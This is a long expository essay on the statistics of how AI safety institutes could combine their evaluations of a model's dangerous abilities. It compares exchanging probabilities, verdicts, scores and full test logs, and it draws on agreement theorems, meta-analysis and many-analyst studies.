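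### Substitutes and complements

Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once someone knows the other, and complements if each is worth more. One way to measure worth is by how much a piece of information reduces the squared error of an estimate, which is the average of (probability − truth)², where truth is 1 or 0. The table compares the two scores in the invented example with two tests for a dangerous ability that are each right 80 per cent of the time and independent given the truth. The prior is 0.5 in both cases.

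| | Error with no result | With one result | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests for the same ability | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Do the two scores differ? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first ability test reduces the error by 0.09 and the second reduces it by only another 0.04, so the tests are substitutes. In the case of the two scores, the first alone does not reduce the error, but the second reduces it by 0.25 for someone who already has the first.

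Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that when two parties whose information is substitutable are close to agreement, they are also close to what they would believe if they had shared everything. The proof requires the information to stay substitutable whatever the parties have already revealed.

Kong and Schoenebeck separately reached a similar result for any number of parties. They count the parties' information as substitutes if it is independent given the outcome, which includes the case above with posteriors of 0.5 and 0.6. When everyone nearly agrees, any one party's unshared information is worth at most a small amount, ε. Substitutes are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values, so the unshared information of all n parties is worth at most nε. The argument fails for complements, because two pieces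 of information that are worth nothing separately can decide the question together.

In both papers, though, accuracy means closeness to the pooled evidence. If A and B both used clumsy prompts, they could agree perfectly, pool all their evidence and still underestimate what the model can do.

*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (Mossel, Sly and Tamuz, 2013) shows that if every member of a group has evidence of the same kind, independent given the truth, and they agree on a posterior, then it is exactly the one they would get from all the evidence, however they reached agreement. If the members' initial beliefs are merely uncorrelated, the paper guarantees only that the chance of the group agreeing on the wrong answer is at most 4D/(n + D), where n is the size of the group and D measures how noisy the evidence is. For a group of ten and a D of 1, that upper limit is 36 per cent.

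Whether two institutes' results are substitutes or complements depends on the question. If the institutes want to know whether a model can break into networks, and each has run its own hacking exercises, their results are roughly substitutes, and they lose little by exchanging only probabilities. If they want to know whether the model is less safe in Farsi than in English, and each has tested one language, their results are complements, because each is worth little without the other. Elicitation can create complements too. One institute may have found a prompt that gets the model to use its tools well, while another has the exercises that need those tools. Both will report weak results, and the danger would show only if someone tried the first institute's prompt on the second's exercises.

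Institutes that exchange only probabilities can also miss faults in a test. Suppose one institute discovers that a widely used AI judge is too lenient. This is no reason to think that any particular model is dangerous, so if its partners ask only how probable it thinks danger is, the institute will report its prior, and they won't learn that all their scores need correcting.

Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, study this kind of loss in networks of artificial agents. Each agent sees one measurement, receives the predictions of some earlier agents and passes on only its best prediction. In their hardest case, three measurements share a large common error, which anyone who had all three could cancel. But if each agent receives a prediction from only one predecessor, no finite chain can guarantee the exact answer, even if it cycles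 through the measurements many times. The worst-case error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the chain's length.

A well-designed network can recover the exact answer if each agent hears from two others, which institutes could arrange. But the number of agents has to grow with the square of the number of measurements, and every agent must know precisely how its inputs relate to the truth. Ten institutes with dozens of tests would find it easier to exchange the measurements.

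### Agreement without a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition that people can check. It assumes only that both parties are calibrated, meaning that things they call 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. In the main example, a doctor and a predictive model have different facts about the same patient. The model gives a probability, the doctor replies with another, and they continue until their probabilities are close. Both then receive the patient's outcome and move on to the next patient.

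The calibration has to hold within the conversation. For example, among all the cases in which the doctor said 0.6 and the model replied 0.4, the outcome should occur 40 per cent of the time. If both sides meet this condition over enough cases, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a share δ of the cases. This is the same limit Aaronson proved, but it doesn't require his assumption of a common prior. The agreed predictions are also more accurate than either side's first ones, although neither side has seen the other's data.

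The parties can become more accurate without becoming fully informed. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) points out that theorems of this kind do not establish whether the parties pool what they know, and adds conditions under which they do.

The institutes would struggle to assemble a long series of cases with known outcomes. A doctor sees hundreds of patients and finds out what happened to most of them, but an institute tests only a handful of leading models a year and may never learn whether a given model could have enabled an amateur to complete a real break-in. Even if the outcomes were known, and an institute had put the probability of danger at 0.3 for each of 20 models, the share that turned out to be dangerous would have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. Its partner could hardly distinguish an institute that was right to say 0.3 from one that should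 have said 0.5. That calculation covers a single figure, and if both institutes used ten levels of probability, they would have 100 pairs of statements to check.

The institutes could still use the method for questions that resolve quickly, such as how likely a model is to solve an exercise nobody has tried on it yet. They would learn which partners tend to be overconfident. But a partner that predicts test scores well may not be good at judging real danger.

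### Yes-or-no verdicts and different thresholds

If institutes exchange only yes-or-no verdicts, they lose much more information than if they exchange probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two parties, Alice and Bob, have to decide whether the probability of a claim is above one half. The probability starts at 0.5, and three facts move it up or down. The first fact moves it by 0.20. The second moves it by 0.15, in a direction that depends on the first and second facts together. The third moves it by 0.10, in a direction that depends on all three. Alice knows the first and third facts, and Bob knows the second.

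In one version, Alice first gives a probability of 0.70. Bob combines this with his fact and says 0.55. Alice can tell from the drop what Bob knows. She then uses the third fact to reach 0.45, and the right verdict is no.

If Alice and Bob can exchange only verdicts, Alice says yes. Bob is at 0.55, so he also says yes. He would have said yes at 0.85 too, so Alice learns nothing from his verdict and stays at 0.70. They agree on yes throughout and are wrong in this case. Across all the possible facts, the agreed verdict is wrong a quarter of the time.

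Shi and colleagues also gave pairs of AI agents different partial views of a maze and had them exchange either proposed moves or probabilities. Exchanging probabilities worked better only when they were calibrated. Probabilities that language models stated in words often did no better than proposed moves, but results improved consistently once the researchers corrected the figures using earlier cases. Solving mazes is very different from judging dangerous models, but the experiments suggest that an institute shouldn't expect much from a partner's probabilities until it knows how that partner uses them.

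How far a bare verdict should move a partner also depends on the threshold. If 60 in 100 dangerous models and 15 in 100 harmless ones would exceed a threshold of 35 per cent, "above the threshold" has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the threshold were 20 per cent, and 90 in 100 dangerous models and 45 in 100 harmless ones would exceed it, the same verdict would have a ratio of only 2. A partner with a prior of 0.2 should move to 0.50 after the first report and 0.33 after the second. "Below the threshold" is stronger evidence when the threshold is lower, because a model that fails to reach 20 per cent is more likely to be harmless than one that fails to reach 35.

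Institutes that weigh the consequences differently may also set different thresholds, so they can agree on the probability of danger and still recommend opposite actions. Collina and colleagues showed that parties can converge by exchanging only the actions they recommend, and in fewer rounds than with probabilities, but in their protocol both sides judge actions by the same set of values. Institutes that answer to different governments may not share values, so they could exchange recommendations indefinitely without converging.

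For catastrophic risks, two probabilities can be close and still reflect a serious disagreement. Agreement to within 0.1 would be useless to an institute that acts when a risk reaches 1 per cent. Frongillo and colleagues point out that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion differ by less than 0.01, though the first is a hundred million times the second. They therefore extended their results to measures that take such ratios into account.

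### Unstated priors and candour

Since the network's guidance doesn't cover interpretation, a member that wanted to apply the theorem would first have to persuade its partners to write down their priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's priors differ only because they have had different information. If he was right, an institute that starts from 0.5 and a partner that starts from 0.2 should be able to identify the information behind the difference and exchange that too. Aumann was less sure, noting that people who respect each other's opinions still keep disagreeing. He suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic errors.

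Such errors are a large part of why people ask for a second opinion. Aaronson observes that a common prior includes common probabilities for every possible way of weighing the evidence. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two institutes that score the same answers differently for reasons neither has thought of. Singapore's test marked the Llama model down on arithmetic problems the model had solved. Singapore's partners could have allowed for this fault in advance only if they had already considered how likely it was.

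The theorem may be more useful for detecting problems. If two institutes have stated their priors, exchanged honest posteriors several times and still disagree, at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, and they have good reason to share their logs. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because institutes can also reach a false consensus. Once two institutes have updated on each other's figures until both report 0.86, they are giving one joint opinion. As with the debugged arithmetic scores, only the figures they settled on before the exchange count as separate opinions.

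This assumes that the institutes report what they believe. An institute that depends on a company for early access to models, or on a government with a stake in the answer, may have a reason to distort its figures. Suppose B's posterior is 0.6 but it reports 0.4. A will infer a likelihood ratio of 2.7 instead of 6, and the pooled posterior will fall from 0.86 to 0.73. Shi and colleagues' work implies that a partner can correct for a consistent distortion, provided that different beliefs always lead to different reports. But the partner would have to learn the pattern from past outcomes, which the institutes mostly lack, and the pattern would have to stay the same from one model to the next.

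An honest institute may also gain by choosing when to share its findings. In a prediction market, where traders earn money by moving the group's estimate towards the truth, Kong and Schoenebeck confirm an earlier result that traders do best to reveal substitutes (information that overlaps) as early as possible and complements (information worth more together) as late as possible. Institutes don't trade, but they compete for credit, and whoever adds the last piece of evidence tends to get most of it. If institutes behave like those traders, they will be slowest to share the findings that are worth least until someone combines them.

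## Pooling separate test runs: a worked example with three institutes

Suppose three institutes want to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Each writes 100 tasks and gives each one to the model once. The model fails a task if it gives help it should have refused, and an institute raises an alarm if the model fails more than 10 per cent of that institute's tasks. The model's true failure rate across all tasks of this kind is 14 per cent, so raising an alarm is correct.

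The institutes can exchange verdicts and follow the majority, or they can pool their logs and judge all 300 tasks together. How often each arrangement leads to the correct alarm depends on chance and on whether any institute has a faulty scorer or a faulty run.

### When nothing goes wrong

An institute working alone has a standard error of

√(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.0347, or about 3.5 percentage points.

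The textbook formula is correct here because nobody repeats a task. The threshold is 4 points below the true rate, or 0.04/0.0347 = 1.15 standard errors. If chance errors follow the normal curve, one institute's score alone has a 0.876 chance of exceeding the threshold and correctly raising the alarm.

The majority raises the alarm if all three institutes do, or if exactly two do:

0.876³ + 3 × 0.876² × 0.124 = 0.96.

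With 300 pooled logs, the standard error falls to √(0.14 × 0.86 / 300), or 2.0 points. The threshold is then 2.00 standard errors below the true rate, and the chance of a correct alarm is 0.98.

The normal curve is only an approximation here, because failures come in whole numbers. If exactly ten failures don't trigger an alarm, one institute's chance is nearer 0.84, but pooling still does better than the majority, and the majority still does better than a single institute.

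The majority does slightly worse than the pool because a verdict leaves out how far a score was from the threshold. Suppose the institutes count 9, 9 and 18 failures. Two of them raise no alarm and outvote the third, although the model failed 36 of 300 tasks, or 12 per cent. Counting the verdicts differently would not help. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that when independent voters are equally accurate and both answers are equally likely beforehand, majority rule makes the fewest errors possible using the votes alone.

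But the institutes don't need to share logs to get a better estimate. The average of their three scores is also 12 per cent, because 9, 9 and 18 failures add up to 36 in 300 runs. As long as nothing has gone wrong, exchanging the three scores is as good as exchanging all 300 logs.

Pooling also reduces false alarms. If the true failure rate were a tolerable 6 per cent, a single institute would raise a false alarm 4.6 per cent of the time, a majority of the three 0.6 per cent, and the pooled test 0.2 per cent. A cautious government might prefer to act whenever any one of the three institutes raises an alarm. It would catch the 14 per cent model 99.8 per cent of the time, but it would also act on the 6 per cent model about 13 per cent of the time.

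### A scorer that misses half the failures

Now suppose one institute's scorer misses half of the failures, perhaps because it searches for a phrase that only some harmful answers contain. That institute will measure a failure rate of about 7 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.07 × 0.93 / 100), or 2.6 points. The threshold is then 1.18 standard errors above its expected score, so it raises the alarm with a probability of only 0.12.

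The majority now depends on both of the other institutes, or on one of them and a lucky result from the institute with the faulty scorer:

0.876² + 2 × 0.876 × 0.124 × 0.120 = 0.79.

Averaging the scores is not much better. The expected average is (14 + 14 + 7)/3 = 11.7 per cent, with a standard error of 1.8 points, and the chance of a correct alarm is 0.82.

If the institutes instead share their logs and each applies its own scorer to all 300, the two with sound scorers both get the right answer with a probability of 0.98. They outvote the third, so the chance of a correct alarm is still 0.98. When three sound institutes run separate tests, they split 2–1 about a third of the time by chance. When all three have read the same logs, a split can come only from how they scored or judged them, so they know to check those steps. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had to track down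 a scoring discrepancy of this kind in 2024.

If all three institutes adopt the faulty scorer, everyone sees a failure rate of about 7 per cent. Pooled logs then give the correct alarm with a probability of 0.02, and the majority of verdicts with a probability of 0.04. Pooling does worse here because it removes chance error, and only a chance error could have produced the alarm. The difference is larger if two of the three have the faulty scorer. The majority of separate verdicts is right 20 per cent of the time, and the majority after pooling only 2 per cent. (The third institute will still almost always dissent after pooling, so its partners at least have a reason to check.)

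Institutes that share a scorer as well as logs can end up less accurate than if they had exchanged only verdicts. Suppose one of the three scorers is faulty and the institutes pick one at random to use on the pooled logs. They have a two-thirds chance of being right 98 per cent of the time and a one-third chance of being right 2 per cent of the time, so their overall probability of being right is 0.66. Exchanging only verdicts would raise it to 0.79. The common scorer does better than that only if the chance of picking the faulty one is below about one in five.

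### A fault in the run

Suppose instead that all three scorers are sound, but one institute made an elicitation mistake. Its prompt was so confusing that the model misunderstood half of the requests it would otherwise have helped with. The true failure rate in that run is 7 per cent, and no scorer can detect the failures that a clearer prompt would have produced.

If the institutes pool the logs without noticing that the model misunderstood the requests in one run, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.82, by the same calculation as for averaging the scores with one faulty scorer. If someone reads the transcripts, notices the misunderstanding and drops the run, the other 200 tasks have a standard error of 2.5 points. The threshold is then 1.63 standard errors below the true rate, and the chance rises to 0.95. It doesn't return to 0.98 because a third of the evidence is gone.

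The table gives the chance of a correct alarm in each case. In the last column, every institute scores all the logs and the majority decides.

| | Majority of separate verdicts | Average of the three scores | Shared logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One faulty scorer | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Two faulty scorers | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Three faulty scorers | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
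| One faulty run, unnoticed | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| One faulty run, found and dropped | – | – | 0.95 |

The last row has dashes because the institutes are unlikely to identify the bad run without reading the logs. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) describes a standard check, Cochran's Q, that needs only the scores and their standard errors. Analysts first take an average that gives more weight to the more precise scores. They then measure each score's distance from this average in standard errors, square the distances and add them up.

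For scores of 14, 14 and 7 per cent, Q is about 3.9. Three sound runs would produce a Q at least that large 14 per cent of the time, so most analysts would attribute the gap to chance. With a conventional 5 per cent cut-off, the check would detect this fault only about 40 per cent of the time.

Institutes also should not drop a run just because its score is low. If they always dropped the lowest of three sound runs on the 6 per cent model, the average of the other two would be about one percentage point too high. To drop a run, they need a reason they could have given without knowing the score, such as a prompt that made no sense. They would normally find that reason in the log.

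### What an outsider can conclude from a unanimous vote

Suppose all three institutes tell a minister that they see no cause for alarm. The minister thinks the failure rate is either 14 per cent or 6 per cent and wants to know how strongly the three verdicts favour the lower figure.

If the institutes ran and judged their tests separately, all three would clear a 14 per cent model with a probability of 0.124³, or about 0.2 per cent, and a 6 per cent model with a probability of 87 per cent. If all three cleared a model, the likelihood ratio in favour of it being the safer one would be about 450.

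If they pooled their logs first, and all used sound scorers and the same threshold, they would clear the 14 per cent model 2.3 per cent of the time and the 6 per cent model 99.8 per cent of the time, a likelihood ratio of a little over 40. That is much higher than the ratio of 8 that one institute could get from its own 100 tasks, but a minister who counted three votes would think the evidence ten times stronger than it is.

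The pooled institutes were bound to agree, because they applied the same rule to the same data, and if one is wrong, they all are. Their agreement is therefore one piece of evidence, based on 300 tasks. It would be no stronger if seven more institutes read the logs the same way and endorsed the result.

As with exchanged probabilities, only the verdicts that the institutes reached before they talked count as separate votes. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), a mathematical study of juries, models jurors who each independently draw some items from a common bag of evidence and form an opinion before discussing the case. Condorcet's 1785 theorem that larger juries are more reliable applies to these first opinions.

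### The effective number of estimates

Most real cases are somewhere between three separate opinions and one. If K estimates are equally precise, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of their average is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The average is therefore as precise as one based on

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. When ρ is 0, three institutes count as three, and when it is 1, they count as one.

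Suppose chance gives each institute's score a standard error of 3.5 points. The institutes all use the same AI judge, whose leniency varies by kind of task, and this adds a shared error that is typically also 3.5 points. Half of the variance in each score is then shared, so the correlation between scores, ρ, is 0.5, and three institutes provide as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. All ten members of the institutes' network would provide as much as 1.8, and no number of institutes could provide more than 1/ρ = 2.

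Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

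Newer models share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth 1.41 independent ones. Across all the leading models in the study, judges from different companies were about as closely correlated as judges from the same one. Institutes that each choose a leading model from a different company shouldn't assume their scorers are independent.

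The effective number measures independence, though, not accuracy. On the same 400 pairs of answers, a panel of ten judges built from small open models was equivalent to 3.75 independent judges, but its majority was right only 60 per cent of the time. The three leading models' majority was right 93 per cent of the time. When Hossain and colleagues put six leading models and five small ones on one panel, it was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges and its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time. An institute choosing a second scorer has to consider both how often it is wrong and whether it is wrong on the same answers as the first.

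The formula also depends on measuring errors against a trusted answer. If three institutes use a scorer that always misses exactly half of the failures, their scores will vary independently around 7 per cent, half the true rate. Anyone who checked only whether the scores varied together would find no correlation and count three independent estimates, even though all three share the same error. Both studies of AI judges avoided this problem by comparing the judges with answers that people had already checked. To do the same for dangerous abilities, institutes would have to check a sample of the logs by hand.

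### When scores are as good as logs

In the example without faults, the average of three scores was exactly as good as the 300 logs. Statisticians who combine medical and genetic studies have worked out how far this holds. Lin and Zeng (2010), in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data*, proved that for all the commonly used statistical models, analysts with large samples gain no precision from the raw data if three conditions are met:

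- The quantity of interest has the same value in every study.
- The nuisance parameters, which are quantities that analysts must estimate but don't care about, have separate values in each study.
- Each study's summary is a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value that makes the observed data most probable.

In this example, the strictness of an AI judge could be a nuisance parameter. If each institute uses a different judge, each has to estimate its own judge's strictness anyway. If they all use the same judge, they could estimate its strictness more precisely by pooling their logs, and the theorem no longer guarantees that sharing scores is enough.

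The statistician Nan Laird put the result more simply in an interview with Louise Ryan, *A Conversation with Nan Laird* (2015), saying that if the models are the same, the results should be the same. She thought researchers often overemphasised individual data, which can be very hard to get, and would do better to find out why studies differ. Ryan once obtained individual records for a review of a prenatal test, but only from a few studies, which tended to be the ones where nothing interesting was happening. Institutes could have the same problem if they shared logs only from tests that nobody considered sensitive.

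The first condition fails if the quantity varies between institutes, for instance because each tests a different kind of danger and wants the average across kinds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Relative efficiency of using summary versus individual data in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that summaries are still as precise as raw data in very large samples, provided the true values follow a normal curve. In smaller samples, summaries can be appreciably less precise. A hundred tasks per institute may well be too few to rely on the large-sample result.

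Whether summaries can replace raw results also depends on how the tests are designed. Agarwala, Park and Roy (2021), in *Efficient Integration of Aggregate Data and Individual Participant Data*, studied trials that compare treated and untreated patients, where the treatment effect is the same in every trial but patients' general health varies between trials. In this setting, summaries are exactly as good as patient records only if every trial treats the same proportion of its patients. By the same reasoning, if institutes comparing a model with and without its safeguards plan to exchange only scores, they should agree on how to divide their runs between the two.

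If they haven't agreed, a few well-chosen logs may be enough. In one of Agarwala and colleagues' simulated cases, ten trials treated between 10 and 80 per cent of their patients. An analyst with individual records from only the four trials with the most extreme proportions could reach 96 per cent of the efficiency possible with records from all ten. A partner that can obtain only some of the logs should therefore start with the tests that had the most unusual designs.

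### When scores are not enough

All of these results assume that the analysts know which statistical model is right, and institutes can easily get that wrong when their tasks differ. Suppose the AI model fails 5 per cent of fraud tasks and 23 per cent of hacking tasks. One institute runs 80 fraud tasks and 20 hacking tasks, and expects a failure rate of 8.6 per cent. Another runs 20 and 80, and expects 19.4 per cent. The first will probably clear the AI model and the second will probably flag it. From the two scores alone, it looks as if somebody has made a mistake, but a breakdown by type of task would explain the difference without any logs.

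But someone has to choose the breakdown in advance. If the first institute arranges its table by topic, a partner can't later use it to find out whether the failures happened mainly in long conversations or mainly after the model had called an outside tool. For the same reason, the institutes needed the logs to examine lower token limits after their 2025 hacking tests.

Institutes can reduce this loss by choosing their summaries well. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) compared several kinds of summary that a medical study might publish. The usual kind gives the average outcome for each type of patient, but analysts could often learn much more from summaries that described the patients at each level of outcome, especially if the outcome was a measurement rather than yes or no. An institute that measures how many steps of an attack a model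 completes could therefore report the typical length, topic and tools of the tasks at each level of success, as well as the average success for each topic.

No choice of summaries protects against a fault the institute doesn't know about. The scorer that missed half the failures would have produced neat breakdowns by topic, length and tool, with every figure half of what it should be. Lin and Zeng's theorem doesn't apply here, because it compares two ways of analysing the same correct data. The gap between 0.82 and 0.98 in the second row of the table comes entirely from the other institutes' ability to rescore the answers.

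### Tests that partly overlap

In the example so far, the three institutes have had no tasks in common. In practice, two institutes may use the same public benchmark, or one may give part of its log to the other, which mixes it with its own runs. Pooling their scores then counts some of the evidence twice, but much less than if both had read exactly the same logs, as analysts do when they all receive one dataset.

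Geneticists have a method for this problem, because studies of different diseases often compare their patients with the same group of healthy people. Han, Sul and colleagues (2013), in *A general framework for meta-analyzing dependent studies with overlapping subjects*, build on a formula by Danyu Lin and Patrick Sullivan that gives the correlation between two studies' results from the number of people they share. For two failure rates, the same reasoning gives

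ρ = shared logs / √(n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of logs behind each score. If two institutes each report a score from 100 logs, and 40 of the logs are the same, ρ is 0.4. If they share 40 tasks but each runs them separately, the correlation is lower, because only the error that comes from the choice of tasks is common. If that accounts for half of the variance, ρ is 0.2.

With ρ at 0.4, the effective number of estimates is 2/1.4 = 1.43, so the two scores together carry as much information as 143 logs, not 200. For a model with a failure rate of 14 per cent, the standard error of the average is 2.9 points, compared with the 2.5 points an analyst would get by ignoring the overlap.

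The institutes have 160 different logs between them. An analyst with the logs can remove the duplicates and get a standard error of 2.7 points. An analyst with only the two scores can't, because each score averages the shared logs with the rest. But if each institute reported one score for the 40 shared logs and another for its remaining 60, the analyst could do the same calculation without the logs.

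When the tests differ in size, the overlap also changes how much weight each score should get. If the two scores have variances v₁ and v₂, and their errors have a covariance of c (ρ multiplied by both standard errors), the most precise average gives the first score a weight of

(v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

and the second score the rest. Suppose the first institute has 100 logs, the second has 300, and 60 are common to both. If the analyst ignored the overlap, the first score would get a quarter of the weight. The correct share is a seventh, because the second score already includes most of the first institute's evidence. If all 100 logs were among the 300, the first score would get no weight at all.

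Han and colleagues tested the method on data from a large British project in which studies of seven diseases, each with about 2,000 patients, used the same 2,938 healthy people for comparison. This made the correlation between any two studies about 0.4. They combined three of the studies using only summary figures. Ignoring the overlap badly inflated the results, but after correcting for it they found the same four genetic regions that the project had found by analysing all the individual data together. In a simulation of ten studies with correlations of 0.9 and no real effect, tests that ignored the overlap found an effect 52 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

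The correction requires knowing how large the overlap is. *A resource of “bottom-line” variant associations for 1,281 complex traits* describes an attempt to combine published genetic studies without that knowledge. It produced about 270,000 associations between genes and traits, most of which had not appeared in any single study. Only 27 per cent of all the associations held up when the researchers checked them against a study they had left out. They considered excluding the overlapping studies but found it impractical, because the publications often didn't make clear whether one study's participants were part of another's.

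Geneticists who don't know the overlap can estimate the correlation from the results, as *A powerful method for pleiotropic analysis under composite null hypothesis* does in its simulations. This works because each study tests a huge number of genetic markers, most of which have nothing to do with the disease. If two studies' results for the irrelevant markers tend to rise and fall together, shared participants are the likely reason. Institutes test far too few models for this to work. They would have to track the overlap themselves, for example by giving every task and every run a permanent identifier and listing the identifiers behind each score. A partner could then count the duplicates without seeing any prompts or answers.

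## Many analysts, one dataset

In the worked example, the institutes with sound scorers reached the same verdict whenever they read the same 300 logs, because they counted failures the same way and used the same threshold. Real analysts have more freedom. Over the past decade, researchers in several fields have given dozens of separate teams the same data and question to see how much their answers differ. The teams collect no data themselves, so the differences come from how they interpret what they are given.

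### Red cards in football

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Every team had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, including skin-tone ratings based on photographs of the players.

The teams reported their answers as odds ratios. Each is the odds of a red card for a player with very dark skin divided by the odds for one with very light skin, so 1 means no difference. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference, meaning one too large to be easily explained by chance, and nine did not. Anyone who hired one of these teams at random would have had a 31 per cent chance of being told there was no clear difference.

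The full range overstates the disagreement, since 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.10 and 1.48. The team that reported 2.93 gave an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so its estimate was very imprecise.

Much of the variety came from which other factors the teams adjusted for, such as a player's position, height or league. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations. One team leader found that adjusting for league and club might explain why some teams saw no significant difference. But the records listed each player's club at the time the organisers obtained the data, and he might have received the red card years earlier at another club. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to try their analysis without it, then let them choose which version to keep.

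Expertise did not explain much of the variation in the teams' results. Of the nine teams with the strongest statistical backgrounds, 78 per cent found a significant difference, compared with 68 per cent of the others, and estimates varied about as much within each group.

The organisers also arranged peer review, circulating descriptions of each team's method with the results removed so that teams could criticise and improve one another's work without knowing what the others had found. The estimates still differed widely afterwards. The teams' opinions converged once they had seen and discussed all the results. When team leaders rated how likely the bias was on a five-point scale, the standard deviation of their ratings fell from 1.20 to 0.70. A government that asked for their opinions only at that stage would have heard much more agreement than there was in the analyses.

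### Immigration, brain scans and finance

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries. The teams had to submit their analysis plans, then test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. They produced 1,253 sets of numerical results. A quarter of the estimates were significant in the predicted direction, 17 per cent were significant in the opposite direction, and the rest were not significant. Of the 89 conclusions the teams drew, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that these data could not test it.

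The organisers listed 107 choices that at least three teams made, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use. Together these accounted for only 2.6 per cent of the variance in the estimates. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs accounted for at most another 1.2 per cent. The organisers also reran every team's code, and some teams changed their results or conclusions because this exposed coding mistakes.

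The conclusions differed much more than the estimates did. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90 per cent of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037 on a scale where 1 would be a very large effect, so nearly every team had found an effect close to zero. But small differences put estimates on different sides of the significance threshold, and the teams' conclusions largely depended on which side their estimates fell. Breznau and colleagues found that teams also drew different conclusions from similar figures, so the threshold was not the only cause. Institutes that exchange only verdicts could likewise believe that they disagree about a model when their scores are nearly the same.

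Brain imaging has produced similar disagreement. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported what happened when 70 teams used the same scans to answer nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region had been active. The scans, described in *fMRI data of mixed gambles from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study*, came from 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84 per cent of the teams said yes to one question, and only 6 per cent said yes to at least two others. On five of the nine, between a fifth and two-fifths of the teams said yes. *The Failure of Blobology* attributes some of the disagreement to the teams' different choices in processing the scans, and some to the yes-or-no format, which turned differences of degree into contradictions.

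The yes-or-no format also made the disagreement harder to measure. In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) looked for social science studies that would let them calculate the spread between analysts. They had to leave out the brain-imaging study because its main results were in that format, and they found only three usable papers, which covered five hypotheses.

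In finance, Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses on one dataset. Their paper, *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), uses its title as a term for the uncertainty that comes from differences between researchers. They found that this uncertainty was sizeable and that participants underestimated it. It was smaller among teams whose work was easier to reproduce or rated more highly, and it shrank when the organisers added rounds of peer review.

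Peer review could have reduced the spread because teams corrected their mistakes, which would make the average answer more accurate, or because they copied one another, which would only make it look more certain. The smaller spread alone doesn't show which happened. Peer review doesn't always reduce the spread, either. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) repeated the exercise with 150 AI agents and different market data, and written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged.

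### Why extra readings cannot remove errors in the data

The experiments imply that ten institutes could read one log and give ten different answers. Their average would be more reliable than a single reading, but only up to a point. The reason is easiest to see by splitting each team's error into two parts:

estimate of team k = truth + e + aₖ

Here e is the chance error in the data, with standard error s, and is the same for every team because they all use the same data. The term aₖ is how far team k's choices move its answer from what an average analyst would get. Its typical size is the between-analyst variation, τ. If the teams work separately, one team's aₖ is unrelated to another's.

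In an average of K teams, the aₖ partly cancel, and their variance falls from τ² to τ²/K. But e appears in every estimate, so it survives averaging in full. The standard error of the average is therefore

√(s² + τ²/K),

which can never be lower than s. If each team had its own data, the chance errors would cancel too, and the standard error would be √((s² + τ²)/K), which approaches zero as K grows.

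Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, illustrate the difference with s = 0.15 and τ = 0.10:

| Number of teams | Standard error, one shared dataset | Standard error, separate datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.161 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.018 |

When ten teams analyse shared data, the error is within about 2 per cent of its minimum, and adding another 90 teams would barely reduce it.

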